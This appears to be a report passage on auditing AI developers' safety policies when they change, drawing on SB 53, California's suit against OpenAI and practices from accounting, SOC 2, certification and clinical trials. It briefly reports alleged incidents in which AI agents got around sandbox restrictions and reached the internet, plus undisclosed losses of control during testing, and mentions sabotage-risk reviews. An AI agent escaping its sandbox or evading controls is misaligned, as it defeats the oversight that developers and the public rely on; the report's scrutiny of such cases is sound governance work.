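OpenAI has separated the document it uses to comply with the law from the policy it sets for itself. On 28 May 2026 it published the Frontier Governance Framework, which it designates as its framework under SB 53. The Preparedness Framework remains OpenAI's own policy, which the company says includes practices that go beyond legal requirements. The Frontier Governance Framework applies only to models above certain computing thresholds, while the Preparedness Framework has no such limit.

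Anthropic likewise calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and keeps "separate compliance frameworks" for laws such as SB 53. It says the policy may serve some regulatory requirements but does not aim to cover them all. Five versions of the voluntary policy took effect between February and July 2026, but the compliance frameworks may have changed on other dates or not at all, so an auditor needs a separate version table for them.

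This division affects which promises an auditor can treat as legally binding.

| Promise | Document | Binding under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable | Frontier Governance Framework | Yes |
| OpenAI will halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards | Preparedness Framework | Doubtful |
| OpenAI's models should follow the Model Spec | Model Spec | No |
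| Anthropic will commission a yearly review of its procedural commitments | Responsible Scaling Policy | Only if its compliance documents include the promise |

The halt is marked "doubtful" because the law can be read either way. SB 53 defines a framework by its function, as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risk. The Preparedness Framework fits that description, and OpenAI says the two documents together describe its practices. If a label were enough to take a document outside the law, a company could put every demanding promise in a voluntary policy.

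On the other hand, the law requires a company to publish and follow "a" framework, and OpenAI has said which document that is. The legal framework refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail on how OpenAI makes deployment decisions, but that reference does not clearly make the whole policy part of the legal framework. I think OpenAI has the better argument for conduct since 28 May. An auditor should still report that the legal status of the promise to halt is unsettled, and should not call a breach of it a violation of the law.

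It is harder to tell which framework applied before 28 May. In its February allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex, the Midas Project assumed that SB 53 required OpenAI to follow the Preparedness Framework. If that was right, OpenAI may have moved the promise to halt out of its legal framework when it published the new document. That would be a material modification, which OpenAI would have had to justify. An auditor should find out which document OpenAI had designated from January to May and whether it explained any switch.

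A voluntary promise can still have legal consequences, because SB 53's ban on misleading statements covers a company's management of catastrophic risk in general. If OpenAI kept developing a Critical model without the safeguards it had promised to specify, California might be unable to penalise the broken promise. But if OpenAI falsely announced that it had halted development, the announcement could be illegal.

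The separation lets companies experiment with ambitious commitments without risking a penalty each time they miss one, which partly answers Mowshowitz's worry that enforcement would punish good promises. But it also means the legal document tends towards the minimum. OpenAI says it designed its framework to meet "baseline legal requirements", and some of its clauses leave little to enforce. For example, the company "may" seek advice from outside experts, so it breaks no promise if it never asks them.

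### How far the privacy cases reach

US consumer protection law has dealt with a similar problem in privacy policies. Gateway Learning, which sold the *Hooked on Phonics* reading programme, had promised not to rent out customers' personal information without their explicit consent. In 2003 it began renting the information to marketers, then rewrote its privacy policy to allow this without notifying the customers whose details it already held.

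The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, brought a case against Gateway in 2004, alleging that it had broken its original promise and had unfairly applied its new policy to information collected under the old one. In a settlement, Gateway agreed to get customers' consent before applying material policy changes to information it already had, and gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals.

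The case supports judging conduct by the promise in force at the time. Gateway's new policy did not excuse its earlier rentals, just as a new threshold should not excuse an earlier failure to protect a model. The FTC also treated the retroactive change as a separate wrong from the broken promise.

The analogy is much weaker as an argument against loosening a safety framework for the future. Gateway's customers had given it their information on certain terms, and it could ask each of them to accept new ones. Most people whom a safety framework protects have given the company nothing and have no contract with it, so it could not collect their consent. The settlement also left Gateway free to apply its new policy to new customers' information, much as a developer can apply a new framework to later conduct.

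A closer parallel would be a business that paid for a year's access to a model because the developer had promised to keep a particular safeguard for that year. If the developer removed the safeguard after three months, the customer could argue that the promise still applied to the remaining nine months. But many safety promises probably do not influence purchases. Few people subscribe to ChatGPT because of how OpenAI defines a Critical model, and the FTC would struggle to show that a change to the definition had deceived them as consumers. The case also ended in a settlement, so no court ruled on the FTC's theory.

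### California's suit against OpenAI

In the first major enforcement action, the California Attorney General's November complaint relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law and does not, on its face, rely on SB 53. It uses the alleged breach of OpenAI's internal policies to support a claim that the company's public assurances about monitoring and secure test environments were misleading. The state could still argue that OpenAI violated SB 53, because the Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones.

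The remedies may help explain the choice. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state wants court orders to stop the alleged practices, repayment of money that OpenAI obtained improperly, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The maximum penalty for a single violation of SB 53 is $1 million, 400 times as much. But when a company breaks its framework, SB 53 lets the state seek only a civil penalty, not an order to change how the company tests its models.

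To bring a claim under SB 53, the state would also have to identify a promise that OpenAI broke. OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework before the July attack on Hugging Face, but the framework mainly covers released models and covers internal ones only in some cases. Its most relevant promise is that "model execution is sandboxed", with outgoing connections restricted by default. The state could point out that the agents reached the internet. OpenAI could reply that it had the restrictions in place and the agents got around them, or that the promise appears in a section about insider threats and concerns the theft of model weights.

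Changing the framework now would do little to help OpenAI in this case, because a court would decide whether its assurances misled people by comparing them with OpenAI's practices when it made them. The complaint also shows why an auditor should collect internal procedures as well as published policies, since a company may have told the public that it followed rules nobody outside the company could read.

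Xinhua also reports the state's allegation that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. An auditor should not treat these allegations as findings. The absence of an SB 53 claim also does not show that OpenAI complied with its framework. The California Attorney General's Office said in a September announcement, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, that it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law.

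### Auditors hired before the standards exist

The White House deadlines come from a voluntary accord that the six companies signed in September. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the accord originally had no dates. By 31 December 2026, each company is now supposed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. It should have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

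Companies may therefore hire auditors a month before they have written the standards. According to The Jerusalem Post, the controls are meant to monitor the alignment of models and ensure that they "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", which is too general to serve as audit criteria. During January, an auditor could check a company against its existing frameworks and the accord's deadlines, but not against minimum standards that do not yet exist.

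Because the standards are internal, each company can presumably write its own, and the announced commitments include no rules on who may change the standards or whether changes must be made public. A company could adopt a demanding standard in January and relax it in March without missing a deadline. If the company is a large developer under SB 53 and the standard is part of the framework that law requires, California would require it to publish the change and its reasons. The public might never learn of a change to a standard kept in a separate internal document.

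The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January to review compliance with the accord. Since the standards are due the same day, the committee may be able to confirm that the standards exist but will have little or no evidence of whether staff follow them. An auditor should test compliance with each standard only from the day it takes effect, and should not use the standard to judge how the company tested or deployed models in 2026.

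## How other audits handle criteria that change partway

The auditors that six AI companies have agreed to hire can borrow from professions that already deal with changing criteria. Clinical trials are the closest parallel, because researchers choose what their own trial will measure and sometimes change it partway through. In accounting and certification, an outside body sets the rules and decides when new ones apply. Some methods from those two fields would do harm if a company could apply them to rules it had written itself.

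### Suitable criteria and changed terms in general assurance

Accountants check many things besides financial statements, such as a company's reported emissions or its compliance with a policy. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) wrote the main international standard for this work, *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013). American accountants follow standards from the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA). Its AT-C 105 applies to all such engagements, and AT-C 205 adds rules for examinations, the most thorough kind. Both build on ISAE 3000, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Clarified attestation standards issued* (2016).

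Before accepting the work, an auditor has to decide whether the criteria are suitable. ISAE 3000 lists five characteristics of suitable criteria, and a scaling policy could lack any of them.

| Characteristic | What it means | How a scaling policy could fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The results help readers make decisions | It covers only released models, but readers are worried about internal use |
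| Completeness | Nothing is missing that could reasonably affect those decisions | It sets thresholds but no deadlines for testing |
| Reliability | Different auditors would reach reasonably consistent results | A threshold depends on the phrase "significantly help" |
| Neutrality | The results are free from bias | The company chose tests on which it expected a low score |
| Understandability | Readers can understand the results | The definition of a key term is in an internal document |

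The AICPA covers much the same ground with four attributes: relevance, objectivity, measurability and completeness.

Under ISAE 3000, an auditor can normally presume that criteria are suitable if they come from a law, or from a recognised body of experts that followed a transparent process. The auditor cannot presume this of a company's own policy and has to assess it. The auditor also cannot use criteria designed for a particular engagement if the resulting report would mislead its readers. The IAASB considers an engagement more likely to have a rational purpose if the intended readers helped select the criteria, which the public has not done for scaling policies.

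When parts of a policy are too vague to test, an auditor can still cover the commitments that are specific enough and tell readers what the report leaves out. Anthropic's yearly review already has this kind of limited scope, covering only the company's main procedural commitments.

Readers also need access to the criteria, which the company can publish or the auditor can include in the report. If a policy changed during the year, readers need the replaced versions as well as the current one, so that they can check a finding about March against the version that applied in March.

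The auditor and the client agree the terms of an engagement in writing, and the client may later ask to change them. Under both ISAE 3000 and AT-C 105, the auditor may agree only if there is a reasonable justification, and must not disregard evidence obtained before the change. A justification might be that readers now need something different, or that the client misunderstood what kind of engagement it had ordered.

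A shortage of evidence does not justify moving from reasonable to limited assurance. With reasonable assurance, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the company complied. Limited assurance involves less work, and the auditor reports only whether anything suggested that the company had not complied. If a client could switch because it lacked evidence, readers would get a weaker conclusion without learning that missing evidence was the reason.

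Suppose a developer hires an auditor to check whether it complied with its policy during 2026, judging each part of the year by the version then in force. In November, the auditor finds that staff skipped a required test in March. The company then asks the auditor to judge the whole year by the current version, which no longer requires the test. The auditor should refuse, because the readers' needs have not changed. If the company had asked for an extra chapter on cybersecurity because a new law required one, the auditor could reasonably have agreed, but the evidence about March would still count.

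This rule applies unchanged to AI audits. A company's board can amend its safety policy without asking the auditor, but the amendment cannot change what the auditor has already agreed to test.

ISAE 3000 also covers criteria that turn out to be unsuitable after work has begun. The auditor must consider withdrawing. An auditor who stays must give a qualified conclusion (favourable except on a stated matter), give an adverse one, or decline to give one. If a developer replaced a numerical threshold in July with a promise to act "when appropriate", nobody could test that promise consistently. The auditor could still report on the threshold up to the day of the change, and explain that the new text made it impossible to reach a conclusion about the remaining months.

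### Replaced controls in SOC 2 reports

Companies that store or process data for others often commission a SOC 2 report. The auditor examines controls over security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, using criteria written by the AICPA. A Type 1 report covers the design of those controls on a single date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked throughout a period, often six or twelve months.

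A company's controls change often as it replaces software and reorganises teams, so it has to describe what changed. The slides for BDO's *Navigating Changes to the SOC 2 Guide* list criterion DC9, which calls for relevant details of significant changes to the system and controls during the period. Management also signs a written assertion. According to the Department of Labor's *Cybersecurity issues affecting health benefit plans* (2022), the assertion covers whether the description fairly presents the system "designed and implemented throughout the specified period". A description of the system only as it stood on the last day would not meet that standard.

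The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US public companies, has a similar rule for controls that affect financial reporting. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2601*, the auditor asks about changes in the controls. If the company's description omits a change that would matter to customers, the auditor describes the change in the report. Changes made more than twelve months before the reporting date normally don't count as significant.

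The AICPA (2018) guide deals separately with changes during a period and changes between periods. If a company replaces a control during the period and the old control mattered to one of its commitments, the auditor has to test the old control for the time before the change and the new one for the time after. If the auditor can no longer test the old control, they have to consider how that affects the opinion.

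For example, a developer promises its business customers that only authorised staff can see their data. Until 30 June, an employee checks every request for access. On 12 July, the company introduces a program to do this instead.

| Dates | Control | Days | What the auditor tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January to 30 June | Employee checks each request | 181 | A sample of requests and the employee's decisions |
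| 1 to 11 July | None | 11 | Whether staff gained access without a check |
| 12 July to 31 December | Program checks each request | 173 | The program's settings and a sample of its decisions |

Even if the program works perfectly, that isn't evidence of what happened in April. An auditor who tested only the controls in place in December would also miss the eleven days with no control.

An audit's result can also differ between parts of the year. BDO's *What to Know* describes updated guidance for SOC 1 reports, which cover controls relevant to customers' financial reporting. The guidance includes sample paragraphs for controls that failed for only part of the period. The audit firm Schellman notes that the SOC 2 guidance also covers controls that did not operate at all during the period, such as a backup site that a company never had to use. An auditor of a scaling policy will often face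 the same situation, because many safeguards apply only after a model crosses a threshold.

These methods suit audits of AI developers. An auditor could ask management to sign a dated list of every safeguard it changed during the year, then look for changes missing from the list. Evidence may be hard to find, because a safeguard that a company used for 27 days may leave few records, and the people who ran it may have moved to other work by January. The company should keep those records when it retires a safeguard, and the auditor may need to start testing before the year ends.

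The comparison is limited because SOC 2 auditors usually see different controls serving the same aim, whereas an AI developer may also change the aim. In the example, the company changed how it checked access but still promised to restrict it. A closer comparison is a change to a company's "principal service commitments", its main promises to its customers. Plante Moran's *AICPA releases new guidelines for SOC 2 reports* (2019) explains that companies have to disclose these in the description. If a company had promised to delete customers' data within 30 days and changed this to 90, the description would have to give both promises for readers to understand the year. But those customers usually have contracts that may hold the company to 30 days, and most of the people a scaling policy protects have no contract with the developer.

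### Policy changes and errors in financial reporting

Under both the international rules (IAS 8) and the American ones (ASC 250), a company may change how it calculates its accounts if a new accounting standard requires it. It may also choose to change if it can justify the new accounting policy, which must give reliable and more relevant information under IAS 8 or be "preferable" under ASC 250.

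When a company voluntarily changes an accounting policy, it normally recalculates the figures for earlier years as if it had always used the new one. Suppose a company reported a profit of $100 million for 2025. In 2026 it adopts a different method of valuing its unsold goods, under which the 2025 profit would have been $110 million. The 2026 accounts show $110 million for 2025, with a note that explains the change and gives the $10 million difference.

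If the company instead discovers that it left $10 million of costs out of the 2025 accounts, it has to correct the 2025 profit to $90 million and disclose that the original figure was wrong. If it revises an estimate, such as how many years its computers will last, it changes the figures only from then on.

| What changed | Figures for earlier years | What the company discloses |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting policy | Recalculated under the new policy | The change, the reasons and the effect on the figures |
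| Estimate | Unchanged | The change and its effect |
| Error | Corrected | That the earlier figures were wrong, and by how much |

These rules have exceptions. A new standard can have its own transitional terms, and a company does not have to recalculate a year's figures if doing so would be impracticable.

A company might prefer to call an error a change of policy, because that makes it sound like a choice rather than a failure. Under American accounting rules, a company that moves from a method the standards never allowed to one they do allow is correcting an error, not changing its policy. An auditor of an AI developer can likewise treat a breach as separate from the amendment that follows it.

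Accountants recalculate earlier years' figures so that readers can compare one year with another. The original accounts remain on file, and the recalculated figures do not show whether the company followed the rules in 2025. Recalculation is therefore not a reason to judge past conduct by the latest safety policy. A compliance finding is about whether the company followed its rules, so auditors should still base it on the version in force at the time.

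Recalculation is still useful as extra information. Suppose a developer ran ten safety tests in 2026 and two missed its three-month deadline. It then extends the deadline to six months, and in 2027 all ten tests are on time.

| | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on time, by the deadline in force | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Tests on time, by the six-month deadline | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Readers need both rows because the first suggests that the developer improved, while the second shows that the longer deadline could account for the whole improvement.

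IAS 8 also forbids hindsight when a company recalculates earlier figures. The company has to use the information that it had, or could have had, at the time. An auditor who rescores an old model test should follow the same rule. If researchers discovered in September how to get better performance from a model, the auditor can't apply that discovery when rescoring the company's June result.

Auditors of US public companies have to draw attention to a material change even if they have no objection to it. Under the PCAOB's AS 2820, the auditor checks four things:

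- The new policy is one that the accounting standards allow.
- The company has accounted for the change correctly.
- The company has disclosed enough about it.
- The company has justified the new policy as preferable.

If the change passes, the auditor still adds a paragraph to the report that refers readers to the company's note. If it fails, the auditor treats it as a departure from the accounting standards, which can lead to a qualified or adverse opinion. When the company has recalculated all the earlier years shown, the paragraph appears only in the report for the year of the change.

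An AI auditor could add a consistency paragraph with almost no extra work. It would be most useful after a clean result, because a reader who sees "complied" two years running will probably assume that the company met the same standard both times.

The check on whether a new policy is preferable is harder to transfer to AI audits. When a US public company voluntarily changes an accounting policy, it has to obtain a letter from its auditor on whether the new policy is preferable. The auditor is comparing methods that accounting standards already permit, and can draw on decades of practice. Nobody has published a list of acceptable thresholds for automated AI research. An outside expert could still write such a letter about an amended threshold, but it would be an adequacy review, and two experts would probably agree less often than two accountants.

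### Overlap periods and cut-off dates in certification

Standards bodies have to move thousands of organisations from one version of a technical standard to the next. They usually let organisations use either version until a set date, when the old one expires.

ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and independent certifiers check whether organisations meet it. The 2022 edition reduced the list of reference controls from 114 to 93, 11 of them new. The International Accreditation Forum, an association of the bodies that supervise certifiers, gave organisations three years to move to the new edition. From 1 May 2024, certifiers had to use it for first certificates and renewals. Certificates still based on the 2013 edition lapsed after 31 October 2025.

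Companies that handle payment cards follow PCI DSS, a security standard from a council that the major card companies founded. The council published version 4.0 on 31 March 2022 and retired version 3.2.1 two years later. It also delayed 51 of the new requirements until 31 March 2025, and treated them as best practice until then. A retailer assessed every February would have had these options:

| Assessment | Versions available | The 51 delayed requirements |
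|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 3.2.1 or 4.0 | Optional |
| February 2025 | 4.0.1, a minor revision of 4.0 | Optional |
| February 2026 | 4.0.1 | Mandatory |

The retailer could choose its version in 2024, but the council had decided which versions were acceptable and for how long. The retailer also had to meet all of one version, so it could not combine the easiest requirements of both. The AICPA takes a similar approach in its proposed attestation standards, which would apply to engagements beginning on or after 15 June 2029. The Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes* explains that an auditor could adopt the new AT-C 205 early only by adopting the new AT-C 105 too.

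A cut-off date for new criteria has to be tied to an event, such as the end of the audit period. The AICPA last replaced its main SOC 2 criteria in 2017. Baker Tilly's *System and Organization Controls (SOC)* (2018) reported that companies could keep using the old criteria during a transition, but had to use the new ones for periods ending on or after 15 December 2018. An audit of calendar 2018 therefore applied the new criteria to the whole year.

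This conflicts less than it seems to with judging each act by the version in force on that day, because the AICPA had published the criteria in 2017, before the audit year began, along with the date on which they would become compulsory. A company could read in December 2017 how an auditor would judge its conduct in January. Applying version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy to the whole of 2026 would be quite different, because that version did not appear until July.

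The AICPA is now preparing another change to its SOC 2 criteria. The public can comment until 15 January 2027, and the new criteria would apply to engagements starting on or after 31 December 2027, though companies could adopt them earlier (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). The AICPA is also consulting on the criteria for describing a company's system (CPA Practice Advisor, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*).

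This time the cut-off depends on when the engagement begins, which is less clear. Fitzgerald (2026), in *The Proposed 2027 SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*, warns that audit firms may interpret it differently when a period spans the date. For a report covering July 2027 to June 2028, the old criteria seem to apply if the company signs the contract with its auditor in June 2027, and the new ones if it signs in January 2028, even though the auditor will examine the same twelve months. A company that could foresee its result under each version could therefore choose the version by deciding when to sign.

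| Event that triggers the new version | Example | Who can influence it |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the report | ISAE 3000, from 15 December 2015 | The auditor, and a company that delays evidence |
| End of the period | SOC 2 criteria of 2017 | The company, if it can choose its audit period |
| Start of the engagement | Proposed SOC 2 criteria of 2027 | The company and the auditor |
| Date of the conduct | Version in force | Nobody, once the conduct has happened |

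The last row is another reason to prefer auditing AI developers against the version in force. The AICPA can allow some choice over timing because it considers both sets of criteria acceptable. But a developer's new policy might be much weaker than its old one, and no outside body has approved either.

The proposed SOC 2 criteria are also hard to match to the current ones, a problem they share with Anthropic's version 3.0. Fitzgerald counts 50 proposed criteria, down from 61, and some of the current ones have no direct successor. The AICPA has not published a table matching the two sets, so every audit firm and software vendor has to make its own.

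Outside bodies also sometimes relax a deadline shortly before it takes effect. The payment card council had told companies to stop using some outdated encryption by June 2016, but in December 2015 it gave most of them two more years. Many companies were not ready, but the extension was controversial among security specialists. The council did not have to make the change itself, so its decision is easier to trust than a company's decision to extend its own deadline.

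AI developers could copy the advance notice. If a company announced a new version 60 days before it took effect, outsiders could object in time and auditors could prepare. Urgent improvements would need an exception so that the notice period didn't delay better safeguards. Letting a company choose freely between versions during an overlap is a bad idea when the company writes both. Staff could follow whichever version suited them at the time, so the weaker rule would in effect apply from the start.

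### Declared and undeclared changes in clinical trials

Before a clinical trial begins, researchers decide which outcomes they will measure. The primary outcome might be the number of patients who die within a year, and secondary outcomes might include pain or time in hospital. Since 2005, leading medical journals have required researchers, as a condition of publication, to register a trial publicly before enrolling the first patient. Readers can then use the registered outcomes as the criteria for judging whether the treatment worked.

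Fixing outcomes in advance matters because chance will make some results look good. Suppose a useless drug has a 5% chance of appearing to work on any single outcome. If researchers measure 20 independent outcomes and can pick which one to report afterwards, the chance that they find at least one on which the drug appears to work is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

By contrast, a company testing for dangerous capabilities may want a low score. Suppose a model is over the threshold but has a 20% chance of scoring under it on any single test. With five independent tests, the chance that it scores under the threshold at least once is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. Real tests of the same ability are not independent, which would lower the figure, but the company could still mislead readers by choosing which test counts after seeing the results.

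Researchers can have good reasons to change the outcome a trial measures. A questionnaire may prove unreliable, or too few patients may die for a comparison of deaths to be informative. Researchers record the change in a dated amendment to the protocol, the document that sets out how they will run the trial. An ethics committee normally has to approve a substantial amendment before it takes effect, unless patients are in immediate danger. ClinicalTrials.gov, the US registry, keeps earlier versions of each entry. Under CONSORT, a widely used guideline for reporting trials, papers should report any changes to the outcomes after the trial began and explain why they were made.

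The best time to change the criteria of a clinical trial is before the researchers know which patients received the treatment, because the results cannot have influenced the change. For an AI developer, the equivalent is to amend a test before seeing how the new model performs on it.

#### The COMPare project

Ben Goldacre, a doctor and researcher at the University of Oxford, and his colleagues examined how well journals enforced these rules. Their COMPare project covered all the trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. The journals were *Annals of Internal Medicine*, *The BMJ*, *JAMA*, *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, all of which endorsed CONSORT.

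For each trial, the team compared the outcomes in the published paper with those in the protocol from before the trial began, or with the registry entry if no such protocol was public. They looked for outcomes that had disappeared and for new ones that the authors had not declared as new. An openly declared change did not count against the authors. Whenever the team found a discrepancy, they sent the journal a letter for publication and recorded what happened.

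| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Trials assessed | 67 |
| Trials with discrepancies that called for a letter | 58 (87%) |
| Primary outcomes correctly reported, on average | 76% |
| Secondary outcomes correctly reported, on average | 55% |
| Undeclared new outcomes per trial, on average | 5.4 |
| Letters that the journals published | 23 of 58 (40%) |
| Trials with a public protocol from before the start | 29 (43%) |

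*JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* published none of the letters they received. The letters that the other journals published took a median of 99 days to appear.

The editors of *Annals of Internal Medicine* published letters but strongly criticised the project. They argued that registry entries are often vague or out of date, and that an early protocol may not include legitimate amendments. They said their own staff read the protocols and amendments during review and sometimes ask authors to add or remove outcomes. They cautioned readers against treating COMPare's assessments as accurate measures of trial quality. Other editors and authors said they lacked space to report every outcome.

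The objection about amendments is a fair defence of the researchers' honesty, since someone who changed an outcome with an ethics committee's approval has not cheated. But it does not answer COMPare's main complaint, that the papers failed to mention the changes. An editor who has seen a confidential amendment may be satisfied, but a doctor reading the paper would not know that the outcome had changed. Lack of space is a weaker defence, since one sentence and an online appendix would usually be enough.

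The 87% figure still needs care because one missing secondary outcome could put a trial in that group, and the researchers may have reported that outcome in another paper. The sample also came from only five journals over six weeks. The 76% figure for primary outcomes is more informative about serious problems. Roughly a quarter of these outcomes, the most important ones, were not reported as planned. The journals had professional editors and had publicly committed to the guideline, so it would be optimistic to expect AI companies to declare every change without someone checking.

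Outsiders could run a similar project on AI developers. They would record the tests and thresholds a company published before training a model, compare them with those in the model's system card, and ask the company about every undeclared difference. They should request all dated amendments before alleging anything, to avoid the dispute COMPare had with *Annals*. The project would depend on companies naming their tests in advance, which Anthropic has stopped promising to do for future safety levels. A company reluctant to publish its tests, perhaps because the details could help an attacker, could deposit a dated copy with its auditor.

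### When the company controls both the criteria and the changes

In most of these fields, the organisation under audit lacks at least one power that an AI developer has. A company preparing its accounts can choose between permitted methods but cannot invent one. A retailer has no say in when the payment card council retires a version of its standard. Researchers choose their own outcomes, but an ethics committee must approve substantial amendments, and someone else runs the registry.

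The rules for reports on a service company's controls come closest to an exception. Under PCAOB standards, the company may set the control objectives itself. The auditor must then be satisfied that they are reasonable in the circumstances and consistent with the company's contracts, and the report must identify who set them. An auditor of an AI developer can do the same, although the developer may have few contracts that mention catastrophic risk.

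| Field | Who writes the criteria | Who controls changes to them | Works if the company does both | Fails if the company does both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General assurance | Anyone, including the company | Whoever wrote them, but the auditor must agree to new terms | Refusing unjustified new terms and keeping earlier evidence | Presuming that the criteria are suitable |
| SOC 2 | The AICPA, with commitments by the company | The AICPA, and the company for its commitments | Describing changes and testing replaced controls | Assuming that the aim stayed the same |
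| Financial reporting | Accounting standard setters | The same bodies, with some choice for the company | Separating errors from policy changes, and the consistency paragraph | Replacing old results with recalculated ones |
| Certification | ISO and the payment card council | Standards and accreditation bodies | Advance notice and naming the version | Letting the company choose the version |
| Clinical trials | The researchers | The researchers, with an ethics committee's approval | Dated registration and declared amendments | Relying on outside approval of amendments |

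The practices that still work for AI developers depend on dates, records and disclosure. An auditor can test a replaced safeguard or report an undeclared change no matter who wrote the policy. Other practices fail because they depend on somebody independent having already judged the new criteria good enough. A certifier can let a company choose between two editions of ISO/IEC 27001 because a company that meets either has reasonable security. But if a developer can choose between two versions of its own policy, meeting the weaker one may be very little evidence of safety.

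A developer could restore some of this independence without giving up control of its policy. It could ask outside experts for a published opinion on each major amendment, or let another organisation hold the official copies. Neither step would stop the board from weakening a rule. An ethics committee can refuse an amendment, but no AI developer has given an outside body that power over its scaling policy.

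Outside organizations have started to set criteria for AI products. In October 2026, the AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company announced a joint certification for AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The certification concerns business risk, so a certified company could still rewrite its promises about catastrophic risk at any time.

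## Writing the engagement terms and the audit report

An auditor cannot stop an AI developer from rewriting its safety policy, but the two can agree in advance on what happens to the audit if the policy changes. They do this in the engagement terms, the contract that sets out what the auditor will examine and how. The audit report must then state which rules applied on which dates and whether the developer followed them.

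### Reviews that developers have promised and published

Few developers had promised compliance reviews before this year. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies on their commitments to outside review. G42 scored 90% for promising yearly external audits of compliance with its framework. Anthropic scored 75% because its review doesn't cover whether its safeguards work. OpenAI, which promises outside checks of its security controls and safeguards but no audit of whether it follows its framework, scored 50%. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI each scored 10%.

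The White House accord may not close this gap. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the companies pledged to work with independent external "auditors or evaluators". A company might therefore keep the pledge by hiring a firm to test its models, even if no one checks whether the company follows its own policy.

Anthropic's policy promises a roughly annual compliance review in two sentences, which don't specify who may carry out the review or whether it will be published. Anthropic is much more specific about outside reviews of its Risk Reports. Those reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them, and Anthropic asks them to publish their findings.

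Anthropic does not seem to have published a third-party compliance review. Its policy page listed none on 1 July 2026. A private review may exist, because the company has promised only to commission one. The only public check of its compliance appears to be its own October 2024 review, which applied version 1.0.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has published several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. In these reviews, METR assesses Anthropic's reasoning about risk, not whether the company followed its policy.

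| Published | What METR reviewed | Policy version in force at publication |
|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 | Pilot report on sabotage risk | 2.2 |
| 12 March 2026 | Sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.0 |
| 8 May 2026 | Automated research section of the February Risk Report | 3.2 |
| 5 November 2026 | Automated research section of the August Risk Report | 3.4 |

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a separate study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens by stating its assessment window, 16 February to 16 March. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on the ninth day of that window. METR did not have to choose between versions because it was assessing risk, but a compliance review of the same four weeks would have needed both versions.

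### What a coverage date settles

Version 3.4 introduced the coverage date. A Risk Report describes Anthropic's models and safeguards as of that date. Anthropic expects this to make thorough reports easier to produce, because staff no longer have to add very recent developments at short notice. A report may still include later information, but Anthropic does not guarantee that this information is complete.

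A report's coverage date determines which facts it describes, but not which version of the developer's commitments applies to it. If Anthropic had published a report on 30 July 2026 with a coverage date of 1 July, the report would have described models that were subject to version 3.3 on 1 July, but version 3.4 would have been in force when it was published. A compliance auditor therefore needs the version number as well as the coverage date.

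METR's August report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that catastrophic risks from the "July 15th models" were low, but finds it plausible that the models had crossed an early warning threshold. This may be the policy's threshold for automated research, which Anthropic had made harder to reach on 8 July, a week earlier. If so, an auditor would have to ask whether any of the same models were already in use on 7 July and had crossed the threshold as Anthropic defined it then.

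### A text that changed during a review

METR has already had to review a document that was about to change. In the February Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not automate the work of its entry-level researchers, relying mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The company wrote that none of them believed the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of the 16 had never directly answered the question, and called this a significant issue with how Anthropic had presented its evidence.

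Because Anthropic was expected to correct the report, METR gave the company two reviews on 27 April, seven weeks after starting work. The first covered the report as it stood that day. The second, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, took the expected corrections into account and dropped the criticism. METR (2026) published both in May, recommended the first to readers, and promised an update if Anthropic's actual changes affected its opinion.

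This kept the criticism on record while giving Anthropic credit for fixing the problem. A compliance auditor could do the same when a company amends its policy after seeing draft findings. But while METR reviewed corrections that Anthropic had not yet made, an auditor should wait until an amendment takes effect, because the board might still change or reject it.

### Terms to agree before the work starts

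Existing guidance gives little help with changing policies. Homewood and colleagues note that a company may have to change its list of controls if it repeats a review, but they do not address which version of a policy a reviewer should apply. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has published a report on third-party assessments that excludes regulatory compliance assessments and broader auditing.

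*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a more demanding kind of audit, which includes ongoing evaluation of a company's practices against "relevant standards". Ongoing evaluation would help an auditor notice amendments, but the definition doesn't specify which version of a standard is relevant. *Frontier AI Auditing* also warns that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. If the engagement terms leave a question open, the company may be able to settle it later in its own favour.

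#### Frozen copies and notice of changes

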